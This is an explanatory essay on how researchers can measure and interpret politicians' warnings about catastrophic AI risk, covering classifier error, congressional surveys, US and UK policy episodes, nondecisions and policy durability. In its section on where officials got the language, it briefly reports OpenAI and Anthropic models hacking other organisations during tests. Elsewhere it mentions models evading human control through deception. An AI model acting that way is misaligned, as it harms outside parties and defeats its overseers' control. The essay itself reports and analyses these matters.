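The simplest method is to search speeches for terms such as "extinction", "existential risk" and "superintelligence", then divide the number of speeches that contain at least one by the number of speeches about AI. This takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it counts denials of the risk along with warnings. In late September 2026, for example, Vice President JD Vance talked about "doomerism" and about Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he did so to reassure people that a robot takeover was "just not gonna happen".

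Changes in official vocabulary can also distort keyword counts. That same month President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers ordinary prediction software (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). During a nationwide halt to flights, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter who said "AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). A keyword list that included "superintelligence" would make federal agencies seem far more alarmed that autumn. California's agencies would seem calmer, because Governor Newsom told them to keep the old term.

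A trained classifier can use more context. People label some passages as warnings or not, and a program learns which patterns of words go with each label, then labels the rest. It can learn that "not gonna happen" usually signals a dismissal, but only if the labelled passages include enough dismissals. Because warnings are rare, people have to label many passages to find enough examples. If warnings appear in 1% of speeches, a random sample of 2,000 speeches contains only about 20 with warnings.

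Researchers can instead give a large language model a codebook that defines each category and have it label or score every passage. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) includes a codebook for congressional hearings that separates grandstanding from questions that seek information. The same distinction would help when coding statements about AI, because a senator who asks a witness whether AI could kill everyone has not made that claim.

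| Statement | Word list | Human coder |
|---|---|---|
| Vance says a Skynet takeover won't happen | Warning | Dismissal |
| The Energy Department funds "Super Intelligence for science" | Warning | Neither |
| Representative Brad Sherman compares advanced AI to the arrival of our ancestors, which went badly for the Neanderthals | Not found | Warning |
| An official says AI raises "national security considerations" | Not found | Coders may disagree |

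To check any of these methods, people code a random sample without seeing the program's answers, and researchers compare the two. They should first check that the people agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleading when warnings are rare. If two coders each picked 5% of speeches at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of them, because they would both leave most speeches unmarked. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

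kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Coders who agreed on 95% of those speeches would have a kappa of about 0.47, which is only moderate.

### Correcting for classifier error

Two numbers from the human-coded sample describe a classifier's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real warnings that it finds. Specificity is the share of other statements that it correctly leaves alone. Researchers can use them to estimate the true share of warnings from the share the classifier reported. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, it starts from the fact that a classifier flags some real warnings and some statements that are not warnings:

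observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 10% of officials' statements as warnings of catastrophic risk, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true share of warnings is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. In 1,000 statements, there would be about 67 real warnings. The classifier would find 53 of them and wrongly flag 47 of the other 933 statements, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

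The corrected share depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the corrected share would be zero, because false positives would account for all the flagged statements. If researchers estimate specificity at 0.95 from 200 human-coded statements that are not warnings, the 95% margin of error is about three points either way. That alone puts the corrected share anywhere from about 3% to 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the classifier is not much better than guessing.

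A low count can also mislead if the classifier is poor. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, warns that when a model misses most of what it should catch, a rate near zero reveals little about the true rate. A researcher who found almost no catastrophic-risk language in a parliament would need to have people read some of the speeches the classifier did not flag.

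Error rates can also change over time. For example, if officials started calling all AI "Super Intelligence", specificity might fall from 0.95 to 0.90. The observed share would then rise from 10% to nearly 15%, even if the true share stayed at 6.7%. Researchers who compare years therefore need a fresh human-coded sample for each year.

### Two surveys of Congress

In January 2026 a blogger published a survey of every member of Congress, automated with two language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI, and GPT-4o scored the statements on how seriously the member took human-level AI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity and how much they focused on competition with China. The search found no substantial statements from 151 members, so they got no scores. Counting them as unworried would be a mistake, because the survey has no data on their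 views.

About 20 members took human-level AI seriously, and the survey found no party split on that question. But taking human-level AI seriously is different from fearing it. The blogger listed 21 members with a short description of each one's views, and sorting them by party gives:

| Members listed | Democrats and Bernie Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Take human-level AI seriously | 11 | 10 |
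| Of these, express at least some worry about safety | 10 | 4 |

Most of the other Republicans worried about losing a race with China. A researcher could therefore truthfully report either an even split between the parties or a large Democratic majority from the same 21 people. The numbers are small, and some descriptions are uncertain, with members listed as "maybe" or "somewhat" concerned about safety. The blogger checked many of the quotations and a few of the scores by hand but did not publish error rates, so nobody can correct the results for errors.

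Five months later Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news site, classified 256 members by hand as critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. (Her party totals add up to 255.) She found that nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15% of each party took the opposite view.

The two results do not conflict, because they measure different things. Mathur recorded members' general attitude to AI and its regulation. A senator who feared for Americans' privacy could count as critical without mentioning catastrophe. A Republican who expected human-level AI soon and wanted America to build it first would probably count as positive in her survey and as serious about human-level AI in the automated one. Neither the number of critical Democrats at NOTUS nor the 20 members in the automated survey shows how many members use catastrophic-risk language.

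Mathur also emailed members to ask whether they agreed with their labels. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. Anxious press staff told her that "critical" was too simple for Democrats who also supported innovation. Her first version put about a dozen more Democrats in that category than the final one. One was Dave Min, who had said that he feared "a revolution" if Congress did not deal with AI. After he sent her a more balanced statement, she moved him to "mixed".

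If about 79 of the 134 Democrats were labelled critical in the end, roughly 91 had been before members replied, so the replies reduced the share from about 68% to 59%. Only one Democrat labelled positive objected, and the only Republican office that asked for a change wanted a more positive label. This one-sidedness suggests that Mathur's survey partly measures how members want to be seen. Their replies could correct a real misreading, but they could also replace a sincere remark with a safer one. Publishing both labels would be better, because the difference between them gives information about political pressure.

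Hearings are a narrower source because members who don't sit on the relevant committees seldom speak at them, and witnesses do much of the talking. A count of words spoken there could therefore reflect who was invited more than what Congress thinks. Chamber of Progress, a trade group funded by technology companies, analysed 28 congressional hearings from 2023. Like advocates, an industry group has a stake in how worried Congress appears, which is a good reason to ask either side for its codebook.

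Coding whole meetings can also misrepresent individual members' concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April House roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential". Yet one member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and another asked about AI-generated pornography. Labelling the whole event as existential would count both members as fearing catastrophe.

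### A better method from 33 parliaments

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied what politicians say about AI and jobs, using a method that would also suit catastrophic risk. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, leaving out procedural remarks. They searched these with a deliberately broad multilingual word list and found 19,411 speeches that might be about AI. They then used a language model to select the 5,317 that linked AI to work, which excluded nearly three-quarters of the search results.

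This order is sensible because the model can reject a speech that the list wrongly included but cannot recover one that the list missed. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party family or their own hypotheses, and they required it to base every label on an explicit claim in the speech. On 538 speeches coded by the lead human coder, the model identified the relevant ones with 97.8% accuracy and a kappa of 0.95. Accuracy fell to 85.8% on 190 speeches that were chosen to be difficult and coded by a second person.

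Chueri and Törnberg also measure separately how many speeches are about AI and how many of those deal with work. Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. As a result, speeches about AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches. A study of catastrophic-risk language should report the equivalent three figures, because a rise in warnings could otherwise simply mean that politicians were talking more about AI in general.

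The study coded diagnosis (whether AI is a threat or an opportunity) separately from response (what the speaker wants done). AI safety researchers need this distinction too, because an official can fear extinction and still oppose regulation. The main limitation for studying the United States is that the data come from debates in lower houses, which would leave out senators such as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who give some of the strongest warnings.

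### From Sunak to Trump

The best-known warning by a head of government is Rishi Sunak's speech of October 2023, a week before the British AI safety summit. He said that in extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. He also said that people should not lose sleep over it, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not rush to regulate. A researcher counting alarming words would rate the speech as very alarmed, while one who coded the risks described separately from the policies proposed would record a qualified warning with no request for binding rules.

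President Biden usually spoke more generally about AI's promise and risks. His strongest language was in his October 2023 executive order, which defined the models it covered partly by whether they could evade human control through deception. Biden used milder words than Sunak but did more to bind companies, because his order required developers to report safety tests.

At first, Trump's officials treated fears of AI catastrophe as a political trick. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to capture regulators. The science adviser Michael Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

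Policy then changed more than officials' language did. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release as too dangerous. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump postponed an executive order on AI that month after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to him. The version he signed in June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to "new national security considerations", which may include dangers that an earlier government would have called catastrophic.

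In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to slow down because AI had become an existential threat. PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reports that Trump rejected greater oversight. He also posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". In *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, Sunil (2026) reports that Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and told them not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask government to regulate it. Vance's tone had been very different two weeks earlier, when Lotz (2026) quoted him in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*.

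Vance's position is more consistent than these phrases suggest. IANS reports that he thinks today's frontier models pose a serious hacking risk but won't seize control of weapons, and that he wants to try competition and existing liability law before adding much regulation. Trump's statements are harder to code. Giella reports that on December 4 he praised the term "super intelligence", then said that the technology might at times be "too super" and called for some caution. Coders could reasonably record that as either a joke or a very mild warning.

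Holding office may affect what politicians say. Chueri and Törnberg found that parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI's effect on work as an opportunity, even after accounting for ideology. They could not show that taking office caused the difference, but if it did, a party's calmer tone after winning an election would be poor evidence that advocates had lost influence.

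### Where officials got the language

Sunak's speech has the clearest link to advocacy, because he quoted a sentence that an advocacy group had published five months earlier. But company heads and leading scientists had signed that sentence, and Sunak attributed it to AI experts, so the signatures may be what made it persuasive. He had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May, and his office mentioned "existential threats" afterwards.

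Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain and had found plenty more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden had already been concerned, so the film probably added to a worry he had formed elsewhere.

Members of Congress often name their sources. Representative Don Beyer has cited Geoffrey Hinton, and Debbie Wasserman Schultz has cited experts who helped create AI. Bill Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, reasons from the evolution of deceptive behaviour in animals, and he may have needed advocates less than most of his colleagues. The groups of scientists, company heads and advocates also overlap. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists Hinton, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among people who have expressed worry about existential risk.

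The dates of statements in August and September 2026 help separate some of these sources. On August 10, Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter asking for hearings with the heads of AI companies. It based its warning on recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models hacked other organisations during tests. On September 3, Sanders announced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

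Five days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Common Dreams reports that Sanders and Greg Casar immediately used the resignation to argue for their ban. The resignation cannot have caused the proposal, which came first, but it gave the sponsors a better argument because they could now quote people who worked on the technology.

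Coxon's effect on other members may have been greater. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) cites anonymous sources who said his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were discussing. But OpenAI emailed congressional offices on September 9 to urge safety legislation, so a senator who spoke about AI that week could have been responding to the email or the resignation. Interviews with the drafters could establish whether their work began before September 8, in which case the sources exaggerated Coxon's role.

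Foster said that voters often raised AI with him as their top concern. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Voters may have got this idea from the same scientists, companies and films, so their concern is not necessarily an independent source of it.

A researcher could try to trace a phrase to its source by comparing dates. If a politician starts using an unusual expression soon after a briefing, and colleagues who missed the briefing don't, the briefing is a plausible source. This method works poorly for common phrases such as "existential threat". The politician also may not have written the words. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found a rapid change of style in congressional press releases between 2021 and 2025 that suggests growing use of AI writing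 tools. If staff ask a chatbot to draft a statement on AI risk, its wording could match an advocacy group's without any contact between them.

### Whether words predict votes and bills

*Epistemic orientation predicts legislative effectiveness among members of the US Congress* (2026) measured how much members appealed to evidence rather than intuition in their speeches and found that this predicted their effectiveness as legislators. Effectiveness here means how far a member's bills get, not whether the member supports a particular policy, so the same method would need a different outcome measure to test AI warnings.

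Individual cases suggest that warnings and sponsorship often go together. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, both on the automated survey's list of worried members, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). Sanders and Casar proposed their ban. Raja Krishnamoorthi, also on the list, said he was working on an AGI Safety Act to make human-level AI obey human laws. But the survey quoted that same announcement as evidence of his views, so using it to predict that he would sponsor a bill would be circular. NOTUS has the same problem on a larger scale, because Mathur used members' bills to decide how to label them.

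Sponsors' bills may also address something other than the risks that worry them. Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act aims to protect children from chatbots, so counting it as a response to catastrophic risk would overstate the connection. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) puts consumer protection and restrictions on developers in separate sections, and that division would be a reasonable starting point for choosing bills.

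Recorded votes are even less helpful. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on most state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senators who feared extinction voted the same way as senators who had never mentioned it, so their language could not have helped much in predicting their votes. Another AI measure, on intimate images published without consent, passed 409 to 2, according to NOTUS. Members divide by party much more in their speeches than in these votes, perhaps because leaders seldom hold votes that would split their own side.

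Co-sponsorship varies more, and a fair test could use it. Researchers would score only the statements that members made before a bill appeared, then compare members of the same party who had and had not warned of catastrophe:

difference = co-sponsorship rate of members who gave warnings − rate of similar members who did not

The comparison should also match members by committee, since a seat on a relevant committee makes both speeches and sponsorship more likely. Even a large difference would not show that the words caused the sponsorship, because both could come from the same belief, but it would show that members who use the language are also more likely to act on it. Perhaps 14 members of Congress were worried when the automated survey appeared, so only a very large difference would have been detectable then. The warnings of September 2026 may provide enough new cases for a better test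 once the next Congress introduces its bills.

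## Agenda setting and influence that leaves no record

Meetings, donations, bills and speeches leave records, but a group that persuades a minister to shelve a proposal may leave none. If ministers expect the group to object, they may never make the proposal. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone can study this kind of influence. The question matters for AI because most of what safety advocates have asked for has never come to a vote.

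### Nondecisions and anticipated reactions

The argument began with Robert Dahl's study of decisions on redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl found that different people prevailed on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected to studies that looked for power only in open conflicts over decisions, because powerful people can also keep an issue from reaching the point where anyone votes or rules on it. This is called a nondecision. Lukes (2021) explains in *Power* that Bachrach and Baratz later listed several points at which a demand can fail. People may never voice it, or voice it only in private. Officials may block it before it reaches the people who decide, or an agency may wreck it while carrying it out.

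A demand can fail without anyone refusing it. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes a small town whose school administrators had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew what the town's leaders valued and thought they would lose. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

The rule can also make a weak actor look strong. A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will get them all passed, but this does not show that he has power over Congress. Similarly, an AI safety group that asks developers only for safety plans they already publish may often succeed while changing little.

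Lukes goes further, arguing that the most effective power shapes what people want, so that no conflict arises. Leach's suggestion that industry helped persuade senators that AI is inevitable is a claim of this kind. To test such claims, Lukes recommends watching what people do when the power over them weakens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968. A rough equivalent for AI came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for leading companies to slow down. If senators had thought AI was inevitable mainly because companies told them so, some should then have changed their minds.

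John Kingdon's theory of agenda setting can explain why a policy is missing even when nobody opposed it. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise the theory as three separate streams: problems that get attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which determines whether officials want to act. Major change becomes possible when the three meet in a short "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention often moves on before anyone can design a solution from scratch, and that most windows close unused. Kingdon's theory also implies that a think tank may do its most important work years before a law passes, when counts of meetings and bills would show no results.

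### The objection that nobody can test it

Nelson Polsby, a defender of Dahl's approach, pointed out that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not happen. Researchers who choose the ones they consider important will probably find the hidden power they expected. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, added that the necessary data are hard or impossible to get. He also complained that Bachrach and Baratz's later definition was so broad that officials seemed to make a nondecision every time they won.

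In New Haven, a citizens' commission that included leading businessmen never objected to the mayor's redevelopment plans. Business may not have controlled the mayor, or he may have proposed only what business would accept. Wolfinger, who had observed the mayor directly, argued that the commission had become the mayor's tool. The commission's silence was consistent with all three explanations, and only close knowledge of the people involved could help choose among them.

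Despite his objection, Polsby accepted that researchers could study outcomes that people in the community had openly pursued and failed to get. Such attempts leave traces in drafts, withdrawn amendments and broken promises. Lukes argues that a claim of hidden power needs both a reason to think that people would otherwise have acted differently and a mechanism that stopped them.

His best example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution in two neighbouring Indiana cities. They had similar populations and were equally polluted, but East Chicago acted in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. US Steel's executives seldom intervened; they agreed with campaigners that pollution was terrible, then did nothing. The comparison provides evidence of what Gary might have done without US Steel, but it cannot isolate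 the company's effect because Gary also had a stronger party organisation than East Chicago. Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities, and found that pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI. The ban would have produced nondecisions in all fifty states. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

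The coalition against the ban was broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) names the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the main safety group to publish an account of its part, says it helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators and gather over 25,000 petitions. It also held a press conference with Republican state lawmakers a few days before the vote.

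The 99–1 vote makes the victory look safer than it was. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, its opponents needed only four Republicans. Many of the other 48 Republicans who joined them may have done so because the ban had already lost. To find out who had influence, researchers should therefore look at the first few Republicans to oppose the ban.

The most important senator was probably Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She had agreed with Ted Cruz, the leading Senate supporter of the ban on state AI laws, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that at eight on the morning of June 30, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, phoned Steve Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of his show to attack the ban. By the end of that day, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly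 Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), Blackburn was a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove it. The timing suggests that Davis's campaign may have moved her, but she had already objected that the ban would weaken state laws on children's safety and privacy, and many other people were lobbying her.

The ban also faced opposition in the House, where Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against the whole budget bill if the ban stayed in, according to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025).

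Lukes distinguishes "effective" power, which means making a difference to the result, from "operative" power, which means doing something that would have been enough alone when somebody else also did enough. If the governors and the conservative activists could each have defeated the ban alone, neither made a difference separately, although together they did. It therefore makes sense to estimate the whole coalition's influence first and then what each member added.

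Safety groups probably added organisation and contacts, including with Republican state legislators, whom Republican senators had reason to listen to. They seem to have added little to the argument, since the Republican opponents of the ban talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, and Blackburn talked about children. The vote is decent evidence that safety advocates could help a broad coalition win, but weak evidence that senators had accepted their warnings about catastrophe. Researchers could learn more by asking the governors and state legislators which person or group first contacted them about the ban.

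Opponents of the ban were also defending existing law, which usually helps. Hillier's *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work* cites research by Christine Mahoney finding that 81% of American advocates defending the status quo reported some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. The advantage was smaller than usual in this case because Republicans were determined to pass the bill that contained the ban. The ban's defeat left California and New York free to pass their frontier AI laws later that year, although supporters of a ban have tried again since.

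### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. That July the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation. They had not introduced a dedicated AI bill by early December 2026. This case answers Polsby's objection, because the governing party itself had proposed the measure that was not introduced.

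In September 2026 a government spokesperson said that Britain should not assume its existing rules would always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). In October, Breese described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). By December the government wanted an international agreement first and planned to seek one through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

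The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, then defended not legislating by telling the BBC on December 6 that a British law could lead to the country losing access to the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Officials seldom describe an anticipated reaction so openly. If Reynolds meant it, AI companies influenced the decision, much as US Steel influenced decisions in Gary, whether or not any of them threatened to withhold a model.

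But his statement does not show when the fear arose or whether it was decisive. Ministers may also have wanted to avoid a dispute with the Trump administration, or failed to agree among themselves. Internal drafts could show whether officials were already worried about losing access in 2024 or found that reason later. Researchers could also check how often companies have withheld models from the European Union, which has binding rules. If this has been rare, British ministers either misjudged the companies or had other reasons.

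The government has meanwhile sought some powers by another route. In October it proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). ControlAI's supporters had tried to add emergency shutdown powers to the same bill in March, so their campaign may have contributed to the proposal. However, inspection is a different power from shutdown, and the Hugging Face attack, which came between the two proposals, could also explain the new clause. The clause also makes Reynolds's explanation less convincing, since companies that would withdraw their models over a new AI law might also withdraw them over inspections.

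### Whether talk of extinction crowded out present harms

In 2023 Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian in effect accused safety advocates of producing nondecisions of their own, by drawing Congress's attention away from present harms. Crenson's research gives this charge some theoretical support, because he found that cities concerned with industrial development tended to ignore dirty air. But he also found that raising one issue involving shared benefits, like clean air, tended to help raise others. Campaigns against different AI harms could therefore compete with each other or help each other.

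*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits, then said how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophic risk increased worry about catastrophe but did not reduce worry about present harms, which remained the greater concern.

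The experiments were large enough to detect a fairly small effect, so a substantial distraction effect should have been visible. If the researchers had divided participants equally among the three experiments and three kinds of headline, each group would have had 1,200 people, and the margin of error for a difference between two groups would have been about 0.08 standard deviations.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating this result as showing that the common claim about distraction is false. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. Participants could worry about both without rationing anything, but committees have limited time for hearings and a senator's staff can draft only so many bills. Participants also read a few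 headlines once, whereas legislators hear from lobbyists for years.

Evidence about Congress gives the charge little support. Only one of the Senate's nine Insight Forums was about catastrophic risk. Congress later passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but no law to limit catastrophic risk. In the fight over the ban on state AI laws, groups worried about present harms and groups worried about catastrophe were on the same side.

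The charge is more plausible in Britain, where the government's AI institute said in 2025 that it would not focus on bias. But ministers were turning towards crime and national security at the time, so safety advocates may not have caused this. Researchers could test for crowding out by tracking staff time and hearings on each subject. The critics would have a much stronger case if attention to discrimination fell as attention to extinction rose, while total attention to AI stayed level.

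### How to find where a proposal stopped

A researcher can look for nondecisions in four steps:

1. List the options that experts and campaigners had publicly or privately proposed by a fixed date, including options from rival camps.
2. Mark the furthest point each option reached, from a private draft to a law in force.
3. Identify who could have moved it to the next point, and find out what they did and what reason they gave at the time.
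4. Look for a similar place where the option got further, as Crenson did with East Chicago.

Researchers have to list the policy options before studying why any of them failed, or they may choose only options that support a theory. They must also consider that nobody may have stopped a proposal, because some fail when attention moves elsewhere.

Here are the first three steps for some of the options before Congress in 2023 and 2024:

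| Option | Supporters | Furthest point | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause in training | Signatories of the 2023 open letter | Discussion at a Senate hearing | No sponsor; Blumenthal said it would not happen |
| Licences for advanced AI | Researchers at RAND, Sam Altman | Outline by Blumenthal and Hawley | Unclear |
| No Section 230 immunity for AI | Hawley and Blumenthal | Request to pass the bill without a recorded vote | Ted Cruz, who objected |
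| Civil rights rules for algorithms | Lawyers' Committee, ACLU | Bill introduced by Markey | Unclear |

Section 230 is the easier case to document, because Senate procedure let one member block the request and put his objection on the record. Licensing is harder because the proposal first circulated privately. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes an April 2023 email in which Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, attached a detailed licensing proposal, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was not final. By September, licensing was in Blumenthal and Hawley's outline for a law, and Alstott was testifying to senators about existential risk, testimony that Senator Mitt Romney said underscored "the fright that exists in my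 soul".

The outline never came to a vote. Several people could have contributed to that. Chuck Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule and was running his own forums. In the House, Jay Obernolte rejected licensing after talks with IBM and its allies, which is the best lead for anyone who suspects industry influence. But Raji and Anthropic's Jack Clark also objected to licensing, so the opposition came from more than one side.

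A researcher could next ask Blumenthal's and Hawley's staff whether they turned the outline into a full draft and whether they asked for a vote. If they asked and Schumer or a committee chair refused, that person stopped it, and the researcher should examine that person's reasons and meetings. If they never asked, the sponsors stopped it themselves, and the researcher should find out whose opposition they expected. If the staff named IBM, that would be good evidence of influence through anticipated reactions. If they said they had moved on to other bills, Kingdon's closing window would be the better explanation.

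## How long policy wins last

Durability is how long a policy survives after adoption and how much of its content remains. It is a stricter test than adoption, because supporters have to win only once to pass a law but may have to defend it after every election. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that opponents who lose the first vote "can come back and fight another day". His book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other areas after they passed, and found that some lasted while others quietly eroded.

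### How often governments undo policies

Outright repeal is rare. Patashnik cites research by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell on American federal programmes. In each of its first ten years, a programme has about a 1% chance of ending, and a 4% to 5% chance of either ending or changing form. Over the decade, that adds up to about a 10% chance of ending and a 34% to 40% chance of ending or changing. A study that counted only repeals would therefore miss most of these changes. Programmes that survive their first decade are much more likely to continue unaltered.

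Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* explains why repeal is hard. Legislators can add provisions to a new bill to win votes, but a repeal mostly offers a return to the old policy. By the time a repeal is proposed, some groups benefit from the law, and the party that passed it wants to protect its reputation. Ragusa and Nate Birkhead examined 60 years of bills in Congress and found that repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills.

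About three-quarters of the non-ceremonial executive orders issued between 1937 and early 2021 have never been revoked, even though a new president can revoke an order just by signing another one. Some of those orders had already served their purpose, and others had results that no successor could easily reverse, such as a sale of government land. Presidents revoked 21% of orders that directly moved or committed government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, linked the survival of orders to their own features and to later changes in the political climate.

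Biden's October 2023 order on AI was at unusually high risk of reversal. It mostly told agencies to write guidance and required developers to report safety tests. A successor could stop both immediately, and the next president came from the other party. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. Removing a finished rule would usually have required a new round of public comment.

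### What makes a policy last

A statute is generally safer than an order, but support from both parties may protect it from only some threats. Patashnik reports that Ragusa and Birkhead found Congress is more likely to repeal a law if one party passed it alone. Yet Maltzman and Shipan found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) that laws written by diverse coalitions are less durable than laws written by strong, unified coalitions. The findings are compatible because Maltzman and Shipan studied amendments, not repeals. Both parties may want to keep a compromise law but change parts of it.

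Amendments can also strengthen a law. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports a new California proposal to set "speed limits" on AI development. If legislators used it to tighten SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, a researcher who counted every amendment as a loss for safety advocates would misclassify a gain.

Patashnik puts more weight on how a policy changes the groups around it. In *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman (2008) describes Patashnik's argument that airline deregulation lasted partly because it abolished the agency that had defended the old system. New airlines also invested on the assumption that deregulation would continue. Political scientists call it positive policy feedback when a policy creates supporters who then protect it. *Persistent unilateral action* argues that a president's order can start this process for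 groups too weak to win a law. But *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, which discusses President Obama's health and financial reforms, warns that feedback is far from automatic.

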